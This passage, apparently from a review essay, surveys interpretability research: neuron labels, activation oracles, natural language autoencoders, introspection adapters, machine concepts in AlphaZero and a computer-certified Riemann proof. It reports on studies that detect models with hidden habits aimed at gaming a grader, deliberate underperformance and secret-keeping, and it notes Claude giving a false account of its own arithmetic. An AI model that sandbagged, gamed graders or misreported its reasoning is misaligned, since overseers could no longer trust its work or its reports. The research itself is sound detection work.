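Bricken and colleagues explained why training might favour mixed neurons even without superposition. A simple example is a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is active only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is active on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, which gives a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

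But the loss is 0.69 whichever two inputs share a neuron, so this calculation doesn't determine whether a neuron will represent two kinds of car or both cars and cats. Cammarata claims that real networks group related things, so a smaller network has one neuron for cars in general where a bigger one has several for particular cars. Only looking at many neurons can settle whether training does this in practice.

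The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation one still counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to sea voyages and steam engines, so one has to decide whether those are part of the same job. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with such choices and should serve as a rough guide.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, avoids part of this problem by examining what a neuron adds to the computation. It describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest a mix of hacking and the Bible, but its output has a single function, which is to make "John" more probable. In the cases the researchers sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at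 once about 1% of the time or less.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, tests the labels themselves. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. A harder test switches the neuron off, which worsens the predictions of the model containing it, and then substitutes activations predicted from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore capture a good deal of what these neurons do, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are mixed.

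They also found that few neurons matter for any one token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

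This reply doesn't contradict the 90% figure, which inneratom-ai has yet to test, but it does show that the figure would settle little even if correct. If every neuron in the largest Gemma had a correct one-line label, someone reading one label per second would need 79 hours to read the ones that matter for a single token, and would then have to work out how they combine.

An explanation can be shorter when only some neurons matter for the question. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits directly on neurons and reports that these circuits need no more units than circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Facts are harder to explain briefly, because Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

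Labels can be useful even when they don't amount to an explanation. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steering models with neurons chosen partly by their descriptions worked about as well as methods that need training. These neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

### Turning activations into sentences

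Labelling a model's parts one at a time is slow, and a researcher may only want to know what the model is representing at one point in a text. Several teams have therefore trained language models to take activations as input and describe them.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to label the features of Llama 3.1 8B. They could compare these labels with existing ones. Whole activations had no existing labels, so a second model used each description to predict where in a text the activation pattern would be strong. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real patterns.

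| Describer of Llama 3.1 8B | Match with existing feature labels (0–100) | Prediction score for whole activations (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The model described itself better than a much larger relative or an unrelated model of the same size did, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But Llama 3 8B, its close predecessor, described it equally well. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations, which is also how Song, Hu and Mahowald explained models' success at predicting themselves.

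An activation oracle answers free questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, take activations from one model and add them to those of a specially trained copy, much as in concept injection, while the copy reads a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" With $v$ for the borrowed activations and $h$ for the copy's own, the program computes

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

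so that the addition always has the same size as what was there before. The copy learns from about a million examples with known answers, including questions about hidden instructions and exercises in guessing the neighbouring words.

An oracle might do well at this by reconstructing the text that produced the activations and then answering from the text, as any reader could. Researchers call this text inversion. Singh and colleagues found the same problem in introspection tests that a classifier could pass from the input words alone.

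Karvonen and colleagues therefore used facts that never appear in the text. They took models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier tool for examining a model's internals. They also trained models on the tastes of invented people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only the person's name. It got about 14% of the facts right with open models and 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle can therefore extract information that isn't in the text, but most of its answers were wrong, and nobody had trained it to express doubt.

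Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, name two main faults in these oracles. They invent details, and they give answers too vague to be wrong. Better training data reduced both faults. The researchers also asked for the secret word ten times and kept only the answers on which at least eight samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases met that threshold.

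Some apparent failures were due only to a badly placed threshold. In one task, an oracle had to answer yes or no to whether a model's reasoning was flattering the user. It was right 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "no", but the probabilities behind its answers separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83.

Oracles need examples with known answers, and for most activations nobody knows the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the answer key with a round trip. One copy of the model turns an activation $h$ into a text, a second copy turns the text back into an activation $\hat h$, and training rewards both for a close match. With $\bar h$ for the average activation, the score is

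$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

It is 0 if the text is no help and 1 if it allows a perfect reconstruction. The finished pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good score doesn't guarantee that the text is true, because the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

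They also tested whether the texts describe something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The team rewrote the text to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet on the new rhyme, with phrases such as "a ferocious mouse".

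The same texts also contained fabrications. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the poem. The texts were generally more reliable about themes than details. For example, a text might correctly identify a passage as being about a Korean dynasty but wrongly claim that it named a certain king. Claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more often true.

Anyone can check an invented quotation against the passage, but there is no text to check for a claim about what the model suspected or planned. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises confirming such claims by other methods. This worked well when an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts kept suggesting that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions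 into English but not the replies.

Introspection adapters start from behaviour instead of activations. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a model to have known habits, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one small set of extra parameters that makes each copy state its habit when asked. When added to new models with hidden habits, the adapter helped an investigating program identify 59% of them, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that uses the model's internals.

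The adapter's reports often leave out the reason for a model's behavior. One test model had learned 52 odd habits, all aimed at getting high scores from an automatic grader. The adapter's reports covered 16 of the habits but never mentioned the aim. The adapter also too often reports faults that a model doesn't have. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of replies from two models that did underperform on purpose, and in 15.8% of replies from models with other faults, so one such report only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming on purpose.

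### Concepts without a name

All these tools produce output in English, and their makers mostly scored them against English labels. If a model relies on something English has no word for, the tool can only give the nearest phrase.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is a good place to look for such concepts because it learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. They searched for directions that separate positions in its chosen line of play from positions in lines it had searched and rejected.

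Most directions found this way are not useful, so the team filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in new positions. They also dropped concepts that human games could account for just as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied further positions along with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the final puzzles than in the first, by about 6 to 42 percentage points. This is encouraging, but each grandmaster saw only about a dozen puzzles per stage, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra puzzle, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's help.

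The study is relevant here mainly because the grandmasters learned the concepts from examples. Nobody had words for the concepts, so nobody could explain them to the grandmasters. People learn what a "quiet move" is in the same way, long before they can define it.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that machines and people divide the world into different concepts, so familiar words will often mislead. They say people should coin new words for machine concepts and teach machines new words for human concepts. A good new word is precise enough to be informative and general enough to reuse.

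The method adds one word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. Including one such word in a request made the model write answers of a desired length, and including another made its answers vary more.

In a follow-up with Oyvind Tafjord, they asked models to explain the new words, then tested each explanation by substituting it for the word in a request. Some explanations worked. The team also found "machine-only synonyms", existing words that affected the model in the same way as a new word, although people would see no connection between the two.

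These experiments show that a new word can control a model, but not that it can teach a person something, because people already had the concepts of length and variety. The chess research provides evidence that people can learn a model's concepts, but it didn't use new words to teach them. Testing whether a new word helps would require naming one of AlphaZero's concepts and checking whether players who are given the name as well as the positions learn faster than players who are given only the positions.

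### A proof that a computer has certified

Mathematics is a harder test because its words are unusually exact, yet there can still be too many of them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, $\zeta(s)$, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, every zero has a real part of exactly ½, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

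The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports computer checks that also confirmed it.

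To be sure of the result, a person only has to check that the few lines stating the theorem match what Riemann conjectured, that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and that the checking program is sound. They don't need to read the millions of lines in between, which would fill 340,000 pages at 50 lines a page. Even the short version would fill about 1,500 pages.

Mathematicians seem to understand only part of the proof, judging by Alpöge's own account. He chose the general direction, which is much more than confirming that the proof was correct, but even he had trouble keeping up near the end. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

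Mathematicians have faced a similar problem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more than a thousand cases. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy that followed arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about it.

In 1936, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn found a function that shares an important symmetry with the zeta function but has zeros in places the Riemann hypothesis rules out for the zeta function. Any correct proof of the hypothesis must therefore use some property of the zeta function that this one lacks. One candidate is that the zeta function can be written as a product over all the primes. Someone who understands the proof can point to the step that would fail for the other function and explain why. Miller found that people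 generally want this kind of explanation, of why one thing is true rather than another, and a certificate doesn't contain it.

Checking a proof can help explain why it works. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem of his and Dustin Clausen's because he wasn't fully certain of the argument. Half a year later, after the hardest part had been checked, he said the work had also shown him why the proof worked, which he hadn't understood when he wrote it.

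### Are some machine reasons beyond human terms?

The Lean proof is unreadable because it has so many lines. Mathematicians wrote or could follow the definitions used in each one, so the difficulty is different from that of an unnamed chess concept. A network whose neurons all have good labels is unreadable for the same reason as the proof, because it has so many neurons.

Any machine reason can literally be put in human terms, because a model's calculations can be described using operations people understand, such as multiplication and addition. A more interesting possibility is that, for some decisions, no explanation short enough for a person to follow would let them predict what the model does in similar cases.

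A model's inability to state its reasons is poor evidence that its inner workings can't be put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) finds that models have a small set of internal representations available for report, alongside much more automatic processing. But outsiders can sometimes describe what the model can't. Claude gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, while researchers who traced the computation described it correctly in a few sentences.

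A model can hold a huge amount of information and still be explained in words. A million memorised birthdays have no summary shorter than the full list, but anyone can use the explanation "it looks the date up". A decision would be harder to explain if it depended on thousands of weak cues at once, as a verdict on a loan applicant's letter might. Even if every cue had a name, no short list of them would predict the verdict. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows how badly a few numbers can summarise such a model.

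The coverage figures are consistent with this version of the claim but don't prove it. Features were missing for 40% of London's boroughs, which are easy to name, so a gap in the account may come from the limits of the tool. The 2% to 4% of neuron poles that Cammarata calls not yet understood may include something no person could learn, or may just be neurons that need a better description.

The chess experiment can't settle it either, because Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples. The grandmasters' progress shows that people can learn some unnamed concepts, but not how many. To find out, someone would have to teach people the discarded concepts too and test them on positions they hadn't seen.
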